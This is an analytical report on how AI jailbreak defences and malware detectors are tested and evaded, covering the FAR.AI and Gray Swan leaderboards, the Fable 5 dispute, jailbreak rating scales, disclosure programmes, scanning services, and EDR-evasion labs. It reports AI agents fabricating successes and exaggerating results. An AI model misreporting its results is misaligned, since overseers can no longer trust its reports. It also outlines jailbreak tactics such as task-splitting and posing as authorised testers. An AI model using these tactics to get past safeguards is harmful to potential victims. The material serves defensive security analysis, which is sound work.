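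Timm and colleagues built their attacks by combining 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. More than 100 million combinations were possible. They ran 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that experts had put together. The forbidden requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

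| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Luck is unlikely to explain why Grok did worse than Gemini. Using the same type of interval as Timm and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the share of random attacks that would work is 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini.

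Expert guidance helped even more than the counts suggest, because the experts had half as many attempts. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok (about 12 times higher) and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini (about 26 times higher). The experts hadn't tailored their attacks to any particular model, so tailored attacks might succeed even more often. The experts seem to have exploited the same weaknesses as random search, but more effectively, since the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two models and five domains. Random search takes little effort and is probably a decent guide to where a weak model will fail.

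The leaderboard also shows that a new model can be better protected in one domain and worse protected in others. Experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they found about as many or more on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, loosely describes the cheapest result, a $58 attack on Grok, as working in every domain. The technical report required a jailbreak to be universal in only one domain, and those found by random search tended not to work much beyond that. The summary is clearer that the dollar figures measure how hard it is to find an attack using FAR.AI's tools, not what anyone would pay for one. Sellers of video game cheats, by contrast, set prices for a product they have to keep working.

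### What no successes in 1,000 attempts can prove

Suppose that a share p of all the attacks FAR.AI's tools could generate would work on Claude Fable 5. The chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If p were 0.1%, the test would produce no successes 37% of the time, so that result would not be surprising. If p were 0.3%, it would happen only 5% of the time. The usual convention is therefore to say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.3%. For any large test without a success, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same upper limit.

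FAR.AI's tools can generate more than 100 million attacks, so an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate still allows for 300,000 working jailbreaks. The test could easily have missed that many if they were thinly spread.

The calculation explains only part of the difference in dollar costs. A random search needs about 16 attacks on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok. For the two models where it found none, the bound implies an average of at least about 330, or 20 times as many. The costs differ by a factor of about 245, so the rest of the gap must come from other parts of the cost estimate, which includes a correction for redundant attacks and presumably reflects the price of querying each model. Timm and colleagues found that other ways of estimating the cost changed the amounts but not the ranking, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the claim of a more than hundredfold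 gap.

More importantly, the bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way. It doesn't cover even the 500 expert-guided attacks, because the experts didn't choose them at random. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out dynamic attacks, which a customer with query access can carry out by repeatedly querying the model and adjusting the prompt according to its answers.

Timm and colleagues also tested OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak with either method. But according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's experts had developed one in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, including long tasks in which the model acts on its own.

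According to security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar methods. OpenAI says it had also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically.

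The tests don't strictly contradict each other, because OpenAI changed its safeguards between them. FAR.AI's search may have failed on GPT-5.6 Sol partly because AISI had already helped improve it. Still, a published result of zero successful attacks from a fixed set doesn't rule out a jailbreak that experts could find in an afternoon. FAR.AI accepts this, and presents its standard as a minimum that a secure model should meet, not as proof of security. Failing such a test is much stronger evidence that a model is insecure than passing is that it's secure.

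### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December (Gray Swan, 2026). The tracker covers newer models than FAR.AI's July edition, and most of its 17 benchmarks measure risks other than jailbreaks.

One of these benchmarks covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will read. The customer is the victim rather than the adversary, so the results can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's, but they show how widely models can differ. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, puts the rate at which attackers succeed within 15 attempts at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia.

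A success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many attempts it allowed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 2.3% within 15 attempts would rise to about 21% within 150. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be quite different. In the tracker's results on chemical and biological misuse, safeguards also weakened under sustained pressure.

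Google's good result on prompt injection contrasts with Gemini's poor result in FAR.AI's test. The models were from different generations, so Google may have improved its safeguards in between. Equally, it may have worked harder on protecting customers than on restraining them.

### The Fable 5 case

In June 2026, a single report of a jailbreak led the US government to impose controls that took a leading AI model off the market. Much of the public information about the case comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in how people understood it.

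Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the best human experts. The company deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

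Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards before the release. It says none of them found a universal jailbreak. If that is true, Fable 5 did better than any system AISI had tested by the previous December.

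By the earlier arithmetic, if testers had spent 3,000 hours without finding a jailbreak, and jailbreaks turned up at a steady rate, one could say with 95% confidence that finding one takes at least 1,000 hours on average. But the rate may not be steady, because attackers learn as they go, and Anthropic thought that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

Amazon's researchers reported a much narrower finding. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, contacted administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies called them that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At about 5:30 that afternoon, the government sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls, which barred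 foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

Anthropic objected the same day, saying that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, adds that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company then gave the same tasks to other models, and says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also says that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

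A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access. An administration official said that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, sided with the company. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report." She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day, and that a model that couldn't answer them would be of little use for defence.

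Anthropic's comparison is a good argument if it is accurate, because a customer gains little from a jailbreak that only gets him what a weaker model would have given him. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and its description of the finding as routine defensive work doesn't quite fit its own rules. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what the model's classifiers should stop. The list puts exploit development under "high-risk dual use", and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that standard the safeguards seem to have failed at least once, even if the failure did no harm.

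Negotiations took about two weeks. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Like the 4.4% success rate in Anthropic's 2025 tests, this figure is for a fixed attack, so it is a poor guide to how well the classifier would stop someone who changed the technique. Fable 5 also passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. If that is right, attackers lost very little from the fix.

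Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gives no figure. Users had already complained about the first version. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 adversarial prompts, shows how testers can report this kind of error. It pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart and gives every model both a risk score and an over-refusal score. FAR.AI's ranking by cost has no such check, so a model that refused everything would rank first.

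Anthropic also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This would be stronger evidence if it came directly from CAISI, with details of how long it tested and what it tried. FAR.AI's July test, run after the new classifier was in use, provides some independent support because it found no universal jailbreak, but it used only static attacks.

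### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the trouble in June was the lack of an agreed way to judge whether Amazon's finding was serious. After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last.

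An assessor gives the jailbreak a score for each of four things and adds them up:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or tasks it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

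If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which the assessor can raise, for example if no fix is available soon, but can't lower.

Because capability gain depends on what else is available, the same jailbreak can move up or down the scale. The scores below are invented.

| | When a tester finds it | After the technique leaks | After a free tool can do the same |
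|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | Not counted |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 | Not counted |
| Discoverability | 0 | 2 | Not counted |
| Result | 7 points | 9 points | CJS-0 |

Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have rated highly, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak with the same result would rate zero.

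In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released Version 1.0 of a very similar framework. The forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* lists capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery as its criteria. Each gets a score from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, and capability gain again limits how much the others can count. Capability gain scores zero if the attacker could do as well with existing tools, and three if the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic might score zero, because criminals already sell that service.

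A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it is less suitable for judging a provider's safeguards, because a rating can fall to zero without any improvement in them. A provider might also benefit from a competitor's poor security. FAR.AI could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58. If assessors treat whatever a jailbroken Grok offers as already available, they will give a zero rating to a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-protected model. That may correctly describe the extra risk, but if every provider reasoned this way, none would have to fix the problem.

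The frameworks also don't specify who chooses which models to compare against. Under Anthropic's draft, Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0 if the assessor accepts Anthropic's tests of other models. Under the same rules, an official who thought Fable 5 had gone further than those models would give the finding a higher score. The Frontier Model Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. For now, people can use the framework to discuss such a dispute in common terms, but can't rely on it to settle the dispute.

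### What testers may see

Outside testers may have the same access as any customer, or the company may give them much more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards. CyberScoop reports that these testers, from AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found vulnerabilities that the companies hadn't known about.

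Giving testers more access helps them find weaknesses, but it makes their results a poorer guide to what an ordinary customer could do. If an expert who knows how a classifier works needs seven hours to defeat it, someone without that knowledge might need much longer. But a patient adversary may eventually learn some of the same things from the refusals he gets. Testers could report what they knew and could see along with how many hours the attack took, as Libon and colleagues propose for attacks on defences against model copying.

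Companies can usually also decide whether testing happens at all. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. The decision caused concern within the British government. ITPro could not get an explanation from the company for its article *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In October, the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #190* that AISI had regained access.

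The public may never hear about a refusal like this. When a member of parliament asked in January which companies had given AISI early access to their latest models, a minister replied that the government doesn't give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A customer who sees no AISI result for a model therefore can't tell whether AISI ran tests and kept the findings private or never had the chance to test it.

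One remedy is to have outside evaluators work inside the company, where they can follow changes as they happen. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI had agreed to some form of this by December. The evaluators would see far more but would depend more on the company's goodwill. The arrangement is too new to judge by results.

### What testers may publish

Bug bounties bring in people whom no company would think to hire, but they also give the company control over what those people can say. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the bounties that Anthropic and OpenAI run for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, they need the company's consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. The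 company also grades submissions using criteria that participants can't see.

A working jailbreak for weapons questions is dangerous in the wrong hands, so it should stay secret until the provider has fixed it. That doesn't justify keeping it secret indefinitely. The secrecy also makes it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Companies can also publish good results and withhold bad ones, much as antivirus vendors can with the reports they commission.

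Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5, launched after the June dispute, is more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it after settling the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies, but the programme doesn't pay. Because Anthropic's programme for weapons jailbreaks remains closed, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that it adopted these terms under outside pressure.

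Google, Meta and xAI offer less, excluding jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because addressing them takes long-term work by people from many disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

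They want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company and allow publication after a limited time. The CERT Coordination Center, which handled the Cylance flaw, has done this for ordinary software since 1988. Gleave has an interest in this because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies. But part of his complaint is that even FAR.AI, with its contacts, can't make companies act on its findings.

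The disclosure process for software flaws fits jailbreaks imperfectly. A software company can usually fix a particular flaw and show that the fix works, but a provider that retrains a classifier may block the reported prompts and still miss similar ones. An embargo could therefore end with the technique only partly fixed. The person who found the jailbreak is well placed to test the fix, if the terms of the bounty allow it.

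### Testing again after an update

The safeguards on the tested models change while the models' names stay the same. Fable 5 had different classifiers on 10 June than when FAR.AI tested it in mid-July. A result should therefore include the test date as well as the model's name, as FAR.AI's does.

Repeat tests are most useful just after a provider claims to have fixed something, but they don't always happen then. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, OpenAI made several updates, but The Decoder reports that AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it retests reported jailbreaks itself. This is better than not testing, but it means the company decides which variations to try.

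Rerunning the original attack is easy, and if it succeeded on 80 of 100 requests before the update and on none afterwards, the provider has clearly done something about that attack. The same experts would need another day or so with the new version, and permission to try other attacks, to find out whether the update has done more. If they needed seven hours to break the old version and need eight to break the new one, the update has probably blocked one technique without making the system much harder to break. If they are still trying after a hundred hours, the update has probably done much more, although they may also have run out of good ideas.

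FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as companies release new models, which is practical because the test is mostly automated. But a public test becomes easier to prepare for if it stays the same. FAR.AI publishes the types of attack it uses and encourages developers to defend against them, so scores should improve. Some of that improvement will be real protection against common attacks, but some may come from tuning for the test, as antivirus vendors do. FAR.AI intends to revise the set of attacks from time to time, which keeps the test relevant, but a model's scores before and after a revision won't be strictly comparable.

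## What attackers have done with detectors they bought or rented

Criminals rarely publish their test results, so public evidence of how they use detectors comes mostly from prosecutions, leaked chats and mistakes. These cases seldom provide a detection rate, because nobody counted the attempts, but they show what people do with a detector when they stand to make money.

### Scan4You

VirusTotal stores the files it scans, as heise's *Operation Endgame* notes, and shares information about them with security companies. If a malware author tests his program there, an engine that missed it at first may detect it later because he uploaded it.

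Scan4You sold the same kind of verdict and promised not to share anything. Ruslans Bondars, a software developer in Riga, ran it with a childhood friend, Jurijs Martisevs. *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, a study by the antivirus vendor Trend Micro, reports that the service used more than 35 engines and charged 15 cents for one scan or $30 a month for 100,000. The 230 scans in the earlier illustration would have cost $34.50 if bought singly, which is more than a month's subscription.

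Scan4You took a lot of work to run and was not very lucrative. Its operators had to keep dozens of antivirus products updated on virtual machines (simulated computers) and stop the products from reporting to their vendors. Trend Micro estimates that the service earned about $15,000 a month in 2013, the price of 500 subscriptions.

Scan4You had at least thousands of users at its height, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. One of them tested malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million card numbers and 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details from stores across the United States. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer used Scan4You while developing Citadel, malware that infected more than 11 million computers and caused over $500 million in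 fraud losses. He connected the scanner to his malware toolkit so that users could check their programs without visiting the Scan4You website.

These figures measure what the malware did, but nobody knows how many computers Citadel would have infected without the testing. The court put the total loss at $20.5 billion when it sentenced Bondars to 14 years in prison in 2018.

Bondars appealed, arguing in part that the jury should have been told that merely selling something to a criminal doesn't make the seller a conspirator. Judge Diaz (2020) upheld the convictions in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*. He thought the jury instructions had covered the point and that the evidence showed much more than selling. The two men had marketed the service to hackers, used it to develop their own malware, and discussed how to avoid attention from the authorities. The opinion isn't binding precedent,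 and it doesn't settle how a court would treat someone who ran an anonymous scanner without seeking criminals as customers.

Scan4You's promise of secrecy was partly false. In the summer of 2012, Trend Micro noticed that somebody in Latvia kept asking its servers whether it blocked certain web addresses. Minutes later, criminals began using those addresses to spread malware. Scan4You had usually switched off the reports that Trend Micro's product sends about scanned files. But the product looked up web addresses on Trend Micro's servers, so Trend Micro saw every address that Scan4You's customers checked this way. Trend Micro says it could often block a malicious domain before anyone used it.

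The Justice Department says the operation ran from 2009 to 2016, but Trend Micro logged these checks until May 2017, when the service went offline after the two men's arrest. Trend Micro expected the customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the only large rival still running. It saw no significant growth in address checks from that service and concluded that most of the customers had stopped using public scanning services.

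The data don't fully support that conclusion, because Trend Micro had only a sample and usually couldn't see file scans. Some customers may also have built their own scanners, as experienced gangs already did. Rove Digital, an Estonian click-fraud group, had one in 2009.

### AVCheck

Similar sites kept operating after Scan4You was shut down. Risky Bulletin's *Law enforcement take down AVCheck* describes AVCheck as one of several. AVCheck's operators also ran services that disguise malware, so a customer could alter a program with one of those services and then use AVCheck to see whether antivirus software still detected it.

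American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized AVCheck on 27 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* cites an affidavit in which investigators say their earlier undercover purchases confirmed that the services were designed for crime. Before the seizure, the Dutch police used a fake login page to collect data on users and warn them off. They also worked with a group of antivirus companies, because services like AVCheck misuse those companies' products.

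Investigators also captured AVCheck's customer database. It held usernames, email addresses and payment details, according to TechNadu's *Operation Endgame*, and SecurityWeek reports that the data linked use of the service to known ransomware groups. Customers had paid AVCheck to keep their files away from antivirus vendors, but its records gave police a list of people to investigate. Police can't tell from the list which customers got past a victim's antivirus program, or whether they succeeded because of the testing.

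In January 2026, Dutch police arrested a 33-year-old man at Amsterdam's airport on suspicion of running the AVCheck site. Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) confirms the month. He had reportedly moved to the United Arab Emirates around the time of the seizure (SC Media, *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands*).

### Access to EDR products

An EDR product is harder to rent out than an antivirus engine because the customer needs an account with the vendor. SentinelOne describes a busy market in which sellers advertise access to EDR consoles and agents on criminal forums, and Telegram bots handle some of the trading. Other criminals take passwords from the logs of password-stealing malware or bribe employees. Some groups have offered staff at the companies they target more than $20,000 for help.

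Malware authors can also use testing services to try their programs against several EDR products without getting a console or an agent themselves. SentinelOne thinks these services dramatically improve an attacker's chances, which is plausible, but it gives no success rates.

Leaked material from the ransomware group Black Basta shows that the group tested its tools against products from SentinelOne, CrowdStrike, Carbon Black and Palo Alto Networks before launching attacks. This is more persuasive evidence that testing is routine, because the group's members, like Conti's staff, weren't trying to impress a vendor's customers when they discussed it.

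### Three testers who gave themselves away

Vendors have sometimes found an attacker through the copy of their product he was testing. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research and investigation team, did so while investigating an extortion attempt by an attacker who had bought access to a company's network from a broker. The team found two computers involved in the attack that the company didn't recognise, both running older versions of Palo Alto's own EDR product. The attacker had set them up to test a tool for disabling such products. One of the computers was connected to the company's network, so the investigators could look inside it.

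The investigators found copies of the tool, videos of it being used against several vendors' products, and an expense form naming a company in Kazakhstan. They used these to trace a man who they believe, with moderate confidence, sold the tool on criminal forums and probably helped write it. They couldn't tell whether he also carried out the attack, because several people may have shared the machine.

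The attempt to bypass Palo Alto's product failed, but the tool was sold by subscription, and one forum member seemed pleased with how it worked against other products. It is unclear why the tester used old versions. He may have been unable to get newer ones, in which case a success on his own machines might have told him little about whether the tool would work against a victim's current version.

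In July 2025, an attacker started a trial of software from Huntress, another EDR vendor, according to CPO Magazine's *Inside a Threat Actor’s Typical Day*. He had been looking at a Bitdefender product and clicked on a Huntress advertisement. Once he installed the software, his computer set off a burst of alerts. Huntress analysts recognised the machine's unusual name from earlier attacks and removed the software 84 minutes after he had installed it.

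By then Huntress had about three months of his browser history, which showed him researching banks and software companies, translating messages and using AI tools to automate parts of his work. Huntress also linked the servers he mainly worked from to 2,471 user accounts accessed within two weeks. The company at first suggested that he had uninstalled the software himself, but corrected this two days after publishing.

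This case is better evidence about vendor monitoring than about evasion. The attacker may simply have wanted protection. He had also paid for Malwarebytes, another security product, and Techzine remarks that attackers want security software as much as their victims do.

In June 2026, Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* described a small laboratory for developing malware that Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft products would miss. Sophos' analysts found it after an unfamiliar computer registered under a customer's account and triggered alerts about files in a folder called "test". One virtual machine ran the Sophos product, another ran CrowdStrike's, and a third had no EDR product. The third machine would help the tester distinguish a program that a detector had stopped from one that was simply broken.

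AI agents did much of the routine work. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the others. Those agents read published security research, prepared tests and reported results. A person reviewed the output and directed the changes. The laboratory produced nearly 80 software modules covering more than 70 techniques.

The agents' notes recorded many failures at first, then almost universal success after several rounds of changes. Sophos found that the recorded test output didn't necessarily support this. Its director of threat intelligence, Rafe Pilling, suggested in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* that the agents had probably made up some of the successes. Sophos has an interest in doubting that its product failed, but CUJO AI's competition had false successes too, because a programming mistake made it accept files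 that crashed. An attacker who trusts such results may not learn that the malware fails until it runs on a victim's computer.

The case is good evidence that criminals now automate the testing of their attacks against detection tools, but it offers almost none about how often the resulting attacks get past an EDR product. Sophos connects the laboratory's work to ransomware and data theft, and Pilling said the group behind it was still attacking organisations around the world.

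### Switching the detector off

Many ransomware attackers disable the detector before encrypting the victim's files, instead of trying to make the encryption program undetectable. ESET (2026), another antivirus vendor, studied almost 90 tools that criminals have used to do this, which it calls EDR killers. In a typical attack, the intruder gains high privileges on the victim's computer, runs the tool, and then starts the encryption. ESET rarely saw encryption programs that used well-developed ways of avoiding detection.

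Ransomware gangs often produce new versions of their encryption program, and ESET researcher Jakub Souček told The Hacker News (2026) that making sure each one goes undetected can take a lot of time. He also calls encryption "very noisy". A program that rewrites thousands of files in a few minutes is hard to disguise.

As a hypothetical example, if a gang releases 50 versions a year and each takes 10 hours to get past the main products, it spends 500 hours a year on evasion. A disabling tool that takes 100 hours a year to maintain would work for all 50. The gang may not have to provide the tool itself. According to ESET, a gang's operators usually supply the encryption program, while the affiliates who break into companies choose their own disabling tools.

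Of the tools in ESET's study, 54 exploit flaws in a total of 35 legitimate drivers, the software that lets an operating system communicate with hardware. ESET's *EDR killers explained* also describes other tools that leave the EDR product in place but suspend it or cut off its communications. Some customers rely on older software that needs flawed drivers, so vendors can't block them all. ESET advises defenders to stop intruders before they load one.

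This limits what a company can learn about ransomware from a detection rate. The near-perfect scores in certification tests are for products that were running. An intruder who has rehearsed turning the product off, as the man in the Unit 42 case tried to do, doesn't need to get his encryption program past it. The vendor or the company may notice that a computer has suddenly stopped reporting, but laptops often go offline for innocent reasons.

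ESET counted tools, not attacks, so its study can't show what share of ransomware victims had their detector disabled. The data comes from ESET's customers' computers and its own investigations. A gang whose encryption program went unnoticed would be less likely to appear in that data, so the study may slightly understate how often gangs evade detection by going unnoticed.

### Paying customers of AI companies

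A company that hosts an AI model can see every attempt to misuse it, and AI companies' disclosures give some idea of how much this helps them.

In June 2025, OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses. He used each account for a single conversation, made one small improvement to his code, and abandoned the account. On its own, each conversation would have looked much like ordinary programming help, and no account lasted long enough to build a history. OpenAI eventually connected the accounts and banned them. Some of the malware was already in circulation by then, although the company saw no sign that it had spread widely.

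In August 2025 Anthropic described a more damaging customer, a criminal who had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned his accounts once it discovered the operation, but that was presumably too late for most of the organisations.

That November, Anthropic described a campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company doing defensive tests, and divided the work into small tasks that each seemed harmless. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it identified them. The attackers got into a small number of their targets. Claude exaggerated its results to the attackers, for example by reporting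 passwords that didn't work. The agents in the Sophos case seem to have done much the same.

Both methods of splitting up work therefore succeeded for a while. Screening each request separately wouldn't have stopped them. Investigators seem to have stopped them eventually by looking at many requests together. The disclosures can't show how often investigators failed to connect the requests.

The customer in the Sophos case also presented his work to Claude as authorised security testing, and a security vendor found him through its own product. Pilling said Sophos had been in touch with Anthropic about the case. Sophos didn't say whether Anthropic had already noticed him or whether it closed any accounts.

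A determined customer can replace accounts faster than a provider bans them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account, and said the resellers behind the accounts replaced banned ones with new ones. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't check its count. Copying a model also differs from asking it for something forbidden, because most of the individual requests can be innocent. Still, a business that can supply thousands of accounts could easily replace the six that the adversary in the earlier calculation used up on average.

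### Checking who the customer is

Bans are more effective when new accounts are hard to get. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its more advanced models, and it accepts each document for only one organisation every 90 days. Someone with only one passport who needed six accounts in succession would wait about 15 months for the last one.

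An attacker could use other people's documents to pass a vendor's identity check. The ransomware group Nitrogen bought licences from security vendors by posing as real companies, and it set up lookalike web domains and email addresses to do so. A criminal who steals a customer's password doesn't have to pass the check, because the customer has already passed it.

To catch false customers, SentinelOne encourages sales staff to report odd licence requests and recommends automatic checks for signs such as a recently registered domain or a reseller that behaves unusually. The same approach helped it with fake job applicants. It has tracked more than 1,000 applications from North Korean operatives, and its recruiters began to spot the patterns after the security team explained them. SentinelOne doesn't report how many false customers these checks have stopped or how many real ones they have delayed.

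Identity checks are probably most useful for narrow, risky kinds of access. A provider that wants to let security professionals do things it refuses everyone else can examine a few thousand applicants closely, but it can't do that for every customer who wants help with an essay. The provider also can't tell from a check what a genuine customer intends to do, so it still has to monitor how people use their access.

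### Letting the vendor see the test

The vendor cases suggest a fairly simple defence: making it hard to test a product without the vendor seeing. Trend Micro saw Scan4You's address checks because its own servers answered them. Huntress and Sophos saw attackers testing their products because the agents were sending reports. A vendor can make unseen testing harder still by moving more of the detector to its servers, giving trial customers only copies that stay connected, and retiring old versions.

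This also takes advantage of the failures a tester usually has to produce before finding a variant that evades the detector. The successful variant may leave no trace, but the failures set off alerts. In the Sophos case, alerts about malicious files led the analysts to the rest of the laboratory.

The vendor then has to recognise that an attacker is testing its product. Huntress could do so because it happened to know the machine name. Without a clue like that, a computer that keeps triggering alerts could belong to a criminal, a security researcher or a company under attack. Criminals are presumably a tiny share of the people who start a trial, which lowers the odds that any given computer belongs to one.

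A vendor also has to decide when to act. Huntress cut its attacker off in under an hour and a half, which stopped him from learning more about the product but also kept Huntress from watching him further. Trend Micro watched Scan4You for almost five years. This let it block some of the domains used by Scan4You's customers and help the FBI build a case, but those customers could meanwhile keep testing their files against dozens of engines. It seems reasonable for a vendor to keep watching only if it can use what it sees to protect its own customers.

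Measures to stop attackers from misusing detection tools can also burden honest customers. After Huntress published its findings, other security specialists were uneasy about how closely a vendor can monitor anyone who installs its software, according to Techzine. Huntress replied that EDR products need to collect this kind of information to work, and that it had looked further only because of malware alerts. Both points seem right, but a browser history is very revealing, and most people who install a trial have done nothing wrong. Some organisations also have good reasons to keep computers off the internet, and a product that does not work offline would be useless to them.

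Finally, testers can block the reports that a detector sends its vendor about files. Scan4You's operators did this routinely, and a careful attacker can do the same with his own copy unless the product stops working without a connection. If it does stop, he has to either test where the vendor can see it or attack without testing first. Requiring a connection therefore helps the defender, even if some attackers find a way around it.

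### The testers nobody caught

Almost every vendor case above involves a tester the vendor could see, because vendors usually have no other way to learn about the testing. Suppose 1,000 groups rehearse their attacks, 900 of them on machines that send nothing to the vendor, and vendors notice half of the other 100. All 50 known groups would have tested where a vendor could see them. Anyone relying on the published cases would conclude that testers nearly always get noticed, even though 95% of the groups went unnoticed.

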